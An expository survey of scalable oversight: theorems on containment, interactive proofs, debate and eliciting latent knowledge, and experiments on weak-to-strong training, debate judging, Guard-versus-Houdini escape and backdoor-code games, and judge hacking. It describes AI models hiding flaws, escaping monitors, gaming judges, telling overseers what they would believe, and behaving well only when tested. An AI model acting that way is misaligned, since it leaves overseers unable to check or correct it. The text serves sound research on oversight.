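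*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) separates depth of reasoning from beliefs about the opponent more directly than experiments with people can. It tests Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro in four games, including the 11–20 game, against opponents fixed at levels 0 to 9. To play correctly, a model has to reason exactly one level above its opponent. The prompt either describes the opponent's reasoning or shows only a sample of its past moves, from which the model has to infer the level. To distinguish correct derivations from lucky answers, Claude Opus 4.8 extracts the values stated in the written reasoning without seeing the opponent's description or the submitted move.

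One of the four games is the Nash demand game, in which two players claim shares of a sum and receive them only if the claims total no more than the sum. The number-writing game is a version of it. The test defines correct play as the best response to a fixed opponent, so a model that predicts its opponent will demand $9 out of $10 plays correctly by demanding $1.

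## Theorems on what a weaker overseer can check

The players in these games have to predict what the other side will do, while an overseer only has to check an answer. Whether a weak overseer can check a strong agent depends on which cases it has to decide and who helps it find mistakes.

### Rice's theorem and containment

Suppose an overseer wants a program, Harm, that takes any other program with its input and correctly reports whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that no such program exists:

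1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
2. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I.
3. Harm could therefore tell us whether T halts on I. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The argument applies to much more than harm. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any property of a program, but Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a property of the program's description, such as having at most 100 states, is easy to check.

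Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They conclude that nobody can compute such a strategy. This conclusion depends on the requirement to let the machine act when there is no reason to predict harm. Without that requirement, a controller could prevent all harm by blocking everything, or by running only the programs it has proved harmless, though it would then block some harmless ones too.

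Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept Rice's theorem and illustrate it with a program that runs the overseer's verifier on its own code, then does the opposite of what the verifier reported. The program is Scriven's avoider, with the overseer as predictor, and it leads to the same arms race in computing power.

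Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the overseer choose which systems it has to judge. The overseer can start from components it has proved aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Or it can take any program that is certain to halt and add a filter, which tests each output with a judge function and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge function accepts. The filtered system's output then always passes the test, whatever the program inside it does. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words is certain to halt, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not be, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the whole system to stop. The default output may be useless, and someone still has to write the judge function, which they consider the main difficulty in practice.

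Alfonseca and colleagues had already dismissed restricted programs, because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. They are right that considering only one fixed machine does not help if that machine can run any program it receives as input. A time limit on the program does help, because the overseer can then run every case to the end. This may still be too slow to be practical, since checking a neural network on all inputs of L bits takes 2^L runs.

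Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI which rewrites itself will not remain the system that the overseer checked. No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its safety will survive the next modification. Appointing a second AI as supervisor raises the same question about the supervisor. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This conclusion is too strong, because the program behind a filter can change in any way that keeps it halting, and the system's outputs will still satisfy the judge. An overseer can also refuse every modification that comes without a proof of safety, though this means refusing some safe ones.

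### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain by saying "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem instance for which a person has a provably correct solution.

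In the simplest version, the system A always halts, and its task is to determine whether other programs always halt. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "G always halts", G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G halts immediately.

1. Suppose A answers that G always halts. Then G runs forever, and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
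2. So G stops at once, which means that it does always halt.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2 and so prove that G halts. A itself has to say "don't know".

People who trust A can prove more than A can because their trust gives them an extra assumption, just as PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent and PA cannot. If their trust is misplaced, their conclusions may be false. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general. A retrained system could give the right answer about G, but someone could then write a new G for it.

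They also proved a version with time limits. For any number of steps T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust A can show this in a few lines, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Similar results hold for whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and for systems that give roughly calibrated probabilities.

None of this is a problem for an overseer. Abstaining on G is exactly what an overseer would want a system to do, but under this definition a system that abstains on even one such instance doesn't count as having human-level reasoning.

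### Questioning a stronger prover

An overseer that may reject whatever it cannot verify can ask for a written proof, but it can often check more by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time exchanges messages with a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

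A protocol by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson shows how this can work. A prover and a verifier both see two networks, each with a thousand numbered points, some joined by lines. The prover claims that no renumbering of the points turns one network into the other. The verifier doesn't have time to try every renumbering.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renumbers its points at random and sends the prover the result.
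2. The prover says which network it came from.
3. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts only if every answer is right.

If the two networks differ in more than their numbering, a strong enough prover can compare the scrambled network with both originals and always identify which one it came from. If they differ only in numbering, the scrambled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The probability of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. More computation doesn't improve these odds, just as it doesn't help a player in Matching Pennies against an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

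Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with polynomial time can in this way check the result of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory (the class PSPACE), even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that such theorems apply to computations with an exact mathematical definition. They fail in general if the computation can consult a black box, whose answers the verifier can request but whose workings it cannot inspect. Human judgement is such a black box, so the theorems do not cover a question such as whether every clause of a contract is acceptable.

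### Debate between two provers

A second prover solves this problem. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems, each trying only to win the debate, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

To see what such a debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can take the form "is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H accepts?", with polynomially many moves. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the "there is" moves, while Bob argues for "no" and chooses the "for every" moves. Whoever argues for the true answer has a winning reply to everything the other can do. With optimal play, running H once on the moves played therefore gives the correct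 answer, even though that answer depends on an exponentially large tree of possible debates.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round Alice must state the counts for both halves of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

| Disputed range | True count | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob picks |
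|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is not. The counts for the two halves must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. For all numbers of up to 100 bits, 100 rounds would be enough.

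The judge may not have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits a judge must read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of 2^30 logic gates, about a billion. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 30 bits that identify the gate, Alice's value for its output and her values for its two inputs, 33 bits in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that any problem a polynomial-length debate can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

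These results allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and the prime-counting debate shows why they may need it. Bob has to know the true count for each half, and with 100-bit numbers he could not find the counts by testing each number. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy. Their hope for real debates rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they considered an empirical question.

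### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters have realistic limits, the liar can have the easier task. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how this can happen. In the standard example, Alice claims that x, the product of two very large primes, is itself prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.

Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because a fast test shows that x is not prime. But the test does not reveal a factor, and no published method finds one in a reasonable time, so Bob can only guess which interval contains the false claim. Each time Alice divides the chosen interval into ten, he has to guess again, and after k rounds the chance that his interval still contains the factor is 1 in 10^k. Alice does not know where the factor is either. She made her false argument with almost no effort, but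 to refute it Bob would have to solve a problem whose difficulty much of modern cryptography relies on.

This means that a debate between two equally capable systems can favour the liar. It does not contradict the theorem about optimal play, because Bob would factor x if he had unlimited computing power.

### Arguments written out in full

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by designing debates in which the honest side needs only modest resources, however powerful the liar is. Suppose that a person could in principle settle the question by following some instructions for T steps, a few of which require human judgement. In their simplest protocol:

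1. Alice writes out all T steps, including the judgements she expects people to make.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person if it requires judgement.

If Alice is honest, there is no wrong step for Bob to find, so he loses even with unlimited computing power. If Alice lies, Bob can carry out the instructions himself and find the first step that departs from them. Either way, the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. Obfuscation fails because Alice must expand every claim. To argue in this format that x has no factors, she would have to write out an impossibly long list of divisions.

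People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol treats each judgement as a probability. At each step, Alice states how likely a person is to say yes. Bob can stop her once and have the judge test her figure by asking many people. Small errors might add up over T steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K² and does not depend on T.

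The constant is large. When K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step. The researchers' Lean formalisation of the theorem uses different constants.

The assumption about K also excludes some of the cases that motivated the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras begin with legal contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost millions. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. If the probability that a person approves each clause falls from 100% to 99.99%, the probability that they approve every clause falls to about 37%. K is then in the thousands, and K² is far more than the 10,000 judgements needed to read the whole contract. If judgements are perfectly consistent, the simpler protocol needs only one check for the same contract.

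### Probabilities in place of refutations

Writing everything out gives up the main advantage of the original debates, in which the debaters expand only the part of the argument they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that feature and makes Bob's job easier, because he no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument.

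1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the main claim was too high or too low, given his probabilities for the subclaims. If she names the direction correctly, she earns a reward proportional to the discrepancy.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

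In the example with ten intervals, Bob is certain that exactly one contains a factor but has no idea which, so he gives each a 10% chance. To profit, Alice has to pick an interval for which 10% is badly wrong and know whether it is too high or too low. But she doesn't know where the factor is either. The interval she picks most likely contains no factor, in which case Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that interval into ten, his error shrinks to about one point.

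Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with only somewhat more computation than Alice has, Bob can always find probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Refuting her lies might have required astronomically more computation than she has.

This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can assign low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument too. She can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims never add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a doubt of 1% about each study creates a doubt of at most 4% about the conclusion. In an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, a doubt of 1% about each can add up to 10%.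 If every available argument is too fragile, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail.

The theorem's first version defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, and three researchers who joined the paper found and repaired the error. In the July 2026 version, Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The work also increases steeply as arguments become less stable. If a computation of T steps is broken up by repeated halving, the obvious method, Bob's work grows at least as fast as T² by the theorem's formula. The debaters would do less work by writing out the whole argument. The protocol saves them effort only where arguments have a lot of redundancy.

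### One prover and spot checks

Both kinds of debate need two capable systems, one of them willing to expose the other. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked when an overseer needs only one. An earlier theorem rules out a general method for overseeing with one system. If the result depends on every one of many human judgements, a verifier has to check them all unless a second debater points out the wrong one.

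Spot checks are enough if the result is robust. Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgements and its result stays the same even if up to 1% of them are wrong. The prover predicts all the judgements and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing the list later but doesn't reveal it. The prover then gives a short proof that the list leads to the claimed result. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks people the same questions.

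If the claimed result is false, more than 100 of the 10,000 entries must be wrong. A sample of 200 has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of missing all of them, and a sample of 600 has about a 1 in 400 chance.

This protocol is safe only if the prover cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier picks and then reveal whichever list has correct answers there. Chen and colleagues also give a slower protocol, with more rounds of questions, that is safe even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

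### Which guarantees depend on the stronger side's limits

Some security proofs assume that a certain problem is too hard for the cheater to solve. Such proofs are least reassuring when the cheater is much cleverer than the people who made the assumption. The guarantees differ a good deal in how much they rely on assumptions of this kind.

| Method | How much computation a cheater may have | What else the guarantee needs |
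|---|---|---|
| Comparing two networks | Unlimited | The verifier's coin tosses stay secret |
| Debate with optimal play | Unlimited | The honest debater is unlimited too |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Unlimited | A person could check the full argument, and small errors in judgement don't add up |
| Prover-estimator debate | Somewhat less than the honest estimator | For true claims to win, a stable argument whose parts the prover can answer |
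| Spot checks, slower version | Unlimited | The result survives a small share of wrong judgements |
| Spot checks with fingerprints | Too little to break the cryptography | The same |

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that depends on the cheater's computational limits. It queries the black box only once, but the black box has to behave like a low-degree polynomial, which is more plausible for a database than for human judgement. The security proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the short integer solution problem, which is to find small integers, not all zero, that make a weighted sum of given vectors equal zero in modular arithmetic.

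None of these guarantees relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm for 3-SAT faster than exponential but slower than polynomial would not contradict the assumption about short integer solutions. But a prover far stronger than its overseer could be the first to find an algorithm that does contradict that assumption.

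The usefulness of the unconditional results also depends on whether the problems are hard for the judge. If a polynomial-time judge could solve every problem in PSPACE without help, debate would still work, but nobody would need it. Most complexity theorists believe that such a judge can't, but nobody has proved it.

### What the agent knows and the overseer does not

Each of these protocols compares an answer with a standard that the overseer supplies. Doubly-efficient debate defines the correct answer as the one a person would reach by following the instructions with unlimited patience. If that person would be fooled, the honest debater must defend the mistaken answer.

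Christiano described a related difficulty in 2016, which he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer evaluating an agent's action may lack something the agent knew when it acted, even if the overseer is the stronger reasoner. For example, an agent asked to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book. The overseer could understand every sentence without knowing the story was copied, because finding out would mean searching every book. Or an agent might multiply two large primes and present the product as a random number. The overseer could check every later calculation that uses the number without learning its factors. In both cases the agent knows what the overseer is missing, whereas neither debater knew where the flaw was in the obfuscated argument about x. The overseer therefore needs a way to get the agent to reveal what it knows.

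Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave this task the name "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where they know the answer themselves. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

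- One translates what the AI knows into an answer.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

The reporters give different answers when a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have predicted the theft in detail, but the video looks normal, so the second reporter reports the diamond as safe. Training cannot penalise this answer, because the people doing the training believe it.

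Debate helps if an opponent can point to evidence that a person can check, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way. It may not help if the AI's knowledge comes from a computation that people cannot follow even in small steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their theorems require an argument that a person could have checked in full, and a powerful system may reach correct conclusions that have no such argument of reasonable length.

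An overseer could accept arguments that fall short of proof, and Christiano and colleagues describe heuristic estimators that would evaluate such arguments. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, for example that irrelevant arguments leave its estimates unchanged, but they know of no estimator that has all six. They also expect that even a good estimator's estimates would sometimes become less accurate after it was given a valid argument. An agent could therefore mislead its overseer by choosing which valid arguments to show.

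## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger models

The theorems about debate hold when the debaters play optimally, or when the honest one can do a known amount of work. Experiments are needed to show whether language models and the people who judge them come close to these conditions. Since 2022, researchers have built small versions of the problem, in which an overseer has to judge or train a model that is measurably stronger than the overseer.

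### Hiding the answers from the overseer

In most of these experiments, researchers pick questions whose answers they know, such as exam questions or chess puzzles, and hide the answers from a weak overseer. The overseer may be a small model or a person without the relevant training. It supervises a stronger model, and the researchers then use the hidden answers to score the result.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment that became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who know the answers. In an early test, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and also better than they did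 without it.

When the overseer's verdicts serve as training data, a common measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

> (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 90%. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 50% of the gap. If it had learned to copy the weak model exactly, it would have gotten 60% and recovered none of the gap. If it recovered 80% of the gap, it would get 84%, still six points below what it gets when trained on the correct answers.

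The design has two limits, whichever models are used. First, somebody must already know the answers, but people will most need help with questions that nobody can answer yet. Second, the strong model usually isn't trying to mislead anyone, and when it argues for something false, it does so because the researchers told it to. A model with its own reasons to deceive could choose which mistakes to make and behave well whenever it recognised a test.

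### Training on a weaker model's labels

In the best-known experiment on training, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. All the models had GPT-4's general design and training data, but training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

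The experiments covered three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles that required finding the best move, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. Companies use such predictions to train their chatbots, so reward modelling is the closest of the three to real oversight.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Best result with extra methods |
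|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Higher when supervision passed through intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, but only by using the hidden answers to decide when to stop training |

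The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. The supervisor's mistakes also seem hard to copy, since larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did, even though their training rewarded agreement.

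With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less in chess. For chess, Burns and colleagues therefore had each model train a slightly larger one, with two intermediate sizes before the largest. This helped most with the largest students, but it made little difference on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling.

The method that produced the 80% figure rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. It can help only where the student's judgement is better than the supervisor's, and in a real application nobody would have the correct answers to check whether it is.

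Burns and colleagues also saw students overfit to their supervisors' labels. In reward modelling with a wide gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before the student had finished one pass through the examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that fit this pattern, in which the student's error depends on how accurate and well calibrated the weak model is and on how closely the student fits the weak labels.

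Two differences from the real problem may have made the results look too good. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing, so they may find human mistakes easy to imitate. They could then say whatever a person would believe, like the reporter in the diamond example that describes what someone watching the video would think. The students had also probably seen people solve similar problems in their original training data, which makes the knowledge easier to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked the second point with image models, and a student whose original training included no labels still did much better than the old image classifier that supervised it.

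### Debate, consultancy and direct answers

A weak overseer can also question strong models at the time of judging, without training them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared three ways of doing this at Google DeepMind:

- **Direct answering.** The judge picks one of two answers without help.
- **Consultancy.** One strong model argues for an answer, and the judge asks it questions. Each question comes up twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one.
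- **Debate.** Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge reads the transcript.

The debaters were instances of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The experiments used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, both sides had the same information, so the judge's only disadvantage was its weaker ability.

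Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every kind of task. This is a low bar, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time. Direct answering is a harder comparison. When only the debaters had the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text questions where both sides had the same information, the results were mixed:

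| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (as strong as the debaters) | Less accurate |

The weakest judge apparently could not follow the arguments well enough to benefit. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. The theorems assume that the judge can always check the final step, and that assumption failed here.

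Kenton and colleagues also tested the strong model when it argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which was right on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. When the model argued alone as a consultant, it convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges caught its mistakes much more often but also rejected more of its correct answers. Since most of its answers were correct, catching more errors did not always raise overall accuracy.

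Stronger debaters made the judges slightly more accurate. Neither extra rounds nor letting debaters pick the best of four drafts made a significant difference. None of the models had been trained to debate, and their honesty training may have handicapped whichever debater had to defend the wrong answer.

Skilled human debaters have produced clearer results. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges had not read. The judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Kenton and colleagues note that the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the debaters.

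### Overseers and opponents on an Elo scale

To predict how oversight will fare as models improve, it helps to know how the chance of success depends on the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

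> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues matched the models against one another and gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, choosing the ratings that best explained who won. They plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

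They expected each curve to be flat, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again, because a model needs some minimum ability to play at all and cannot improve once it plays perfectly. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy.

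The main experiments used four other games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

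| Game | As general ability rises, the Guard's rating | As general ability rises, Houdini's rating | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays roughly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better because more of their hidden flaws worked. The flaws that worked were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, so the steep curve reflects better programming more than better deception.

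### Stacking overseers

The percentages in the table take into account the use of a chain of overseers. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on until the chain reaches the target. The chain fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and model at each step, but also creates more opportunities to fail.

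For example, suppose the target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings in the game. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer, so a Guard rates 400 points higher than an equally able Houdini.

- **One step.** The gap of 800 outweighs the advantage of 400, so the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time.
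- **Two steps.** Each gap is 400, which cancels the advantage. The chance of success is 50% × 50%, or 25%.
- **Four steps.** Each gap is 200, so each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. The chance that all four win is 33%.
- **Five steps.** The chance falls slightly, to just under 33%.

Stacking lowers the chance of success when the game doesn't already favour the Guard. If the target is 400 points ahead in a game that favours neither side, one Guard succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6%. Engels and colleagues proved that, with these slopes, a single step is best in such a game and in games that strongly favour Houdini.

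### What the curves assume

The 400-point estimates extrapolate beyond the data. General ratings of the models in the experiments ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues assumed that the straight parts of the curves continue without levelling off.

The chain also assumes that each success produces a model that can be trusted completely at the next step, and that the steps are independent. But an overseer may miss the same kind of flaw as the one before it, especially if the earlier one helped to train it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence could make errors either accumulate or shrink, but they tested only single steps in their experiments.

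Research from 2026 gives reasons to doubt another assumption, that the ability to judge rises with general ability. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared how well models judge the safety of answers with how well they do on standard benchmarks, and found no consistent predictor of judging ability across three datasets. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models proved capable judges, and parameter count did not explain most of the differences between judges. Some judges were almost as accurate on general questions as on mathematics, while in other model families the difference was nearly 40%, a variation that a single score for general ability would not show.

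Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raised a further objection to the Debate curve in *Confirmation bias*. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers, without learning anything from the debaters. If so, their advantage would vanish on questions beyond their own knowledge.

### Training against a judge

Judging is harder when the stronger model is trained on the judge's verdicts. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for whatever the judge accepts, so the model may learn to produce answers that look right even if they are wrong. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge can come to accept a larger share of answers while the share of correct answers stays the same.

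A weaker judge may fail to supervise a stronger model because the gap in ability lets the model find mistakes that the judge misses. But the judge's particular blind spots may matter more than the size of the gap. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it includes different judges with similar gaps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* does this, and measures the gap by comparing how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones with how often the model answers correctly.

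Judges of the same size from different model families performed very differently, which favours the second explanation. In the one combination where the judge was smaller than the model, the size gap had no apparent effect. This is weak evidence, because that combination also differed in model family and question template. In the main experiments, the judge was between 1 and 16 times as large as the model, so they hardly test the situation that worries people most, in which the judge is weaker than the model.

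A wider gap also did little harm in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which involved no training. The study used judges from one half-year to estimate the abilities of models from the next, and tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Replacing the chosen judge with another of the three strongest older models typically changed the squared error by 0.30. Having the judge score answers one at a time, instead of comparing them in pairs, changed it by 0.78, so the question format mattered more than the choice among these judges. However, a judge can rank models correctly over many comparisons and still be wrong about many single answers, and an overseer often has to approve a single answer.

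### People as overseers

Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment to find out why people with an unreliable assistant had done so well. On factual questions, people who sent more than one message to the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that careful questioning did not produce the gain. Participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and believed the assistant when they didn't.

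Such a rule can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if the person never checks the assistant's answers. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the assistant is right on 60% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets that 30% right alone and 60% of the rest by deferring to the assistant, for a total of 72%. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, the total is only 60%. The advantage therefore shrinks as models learn more.

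In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, first alone and then after talking with a version of GPT-3.5. The model itself answered exactly three of the four correctly.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation. If they had always accepted the model's original answer, they would have been right 75% of the time. Half of them also read arguments a model had written for both answers. The arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they helped when the model was wrong, as debate had for Kenton and colleagues' judges.

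In 72 cases, a participant ended up with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions. A more capable model would contradict itself less, and a model trying to deceive would try to avoid contradictions.

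In the second study, people had more time and an independent source of information. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look into.

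| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its suggested questions | 73% |
| Ten people with neither | 73% |

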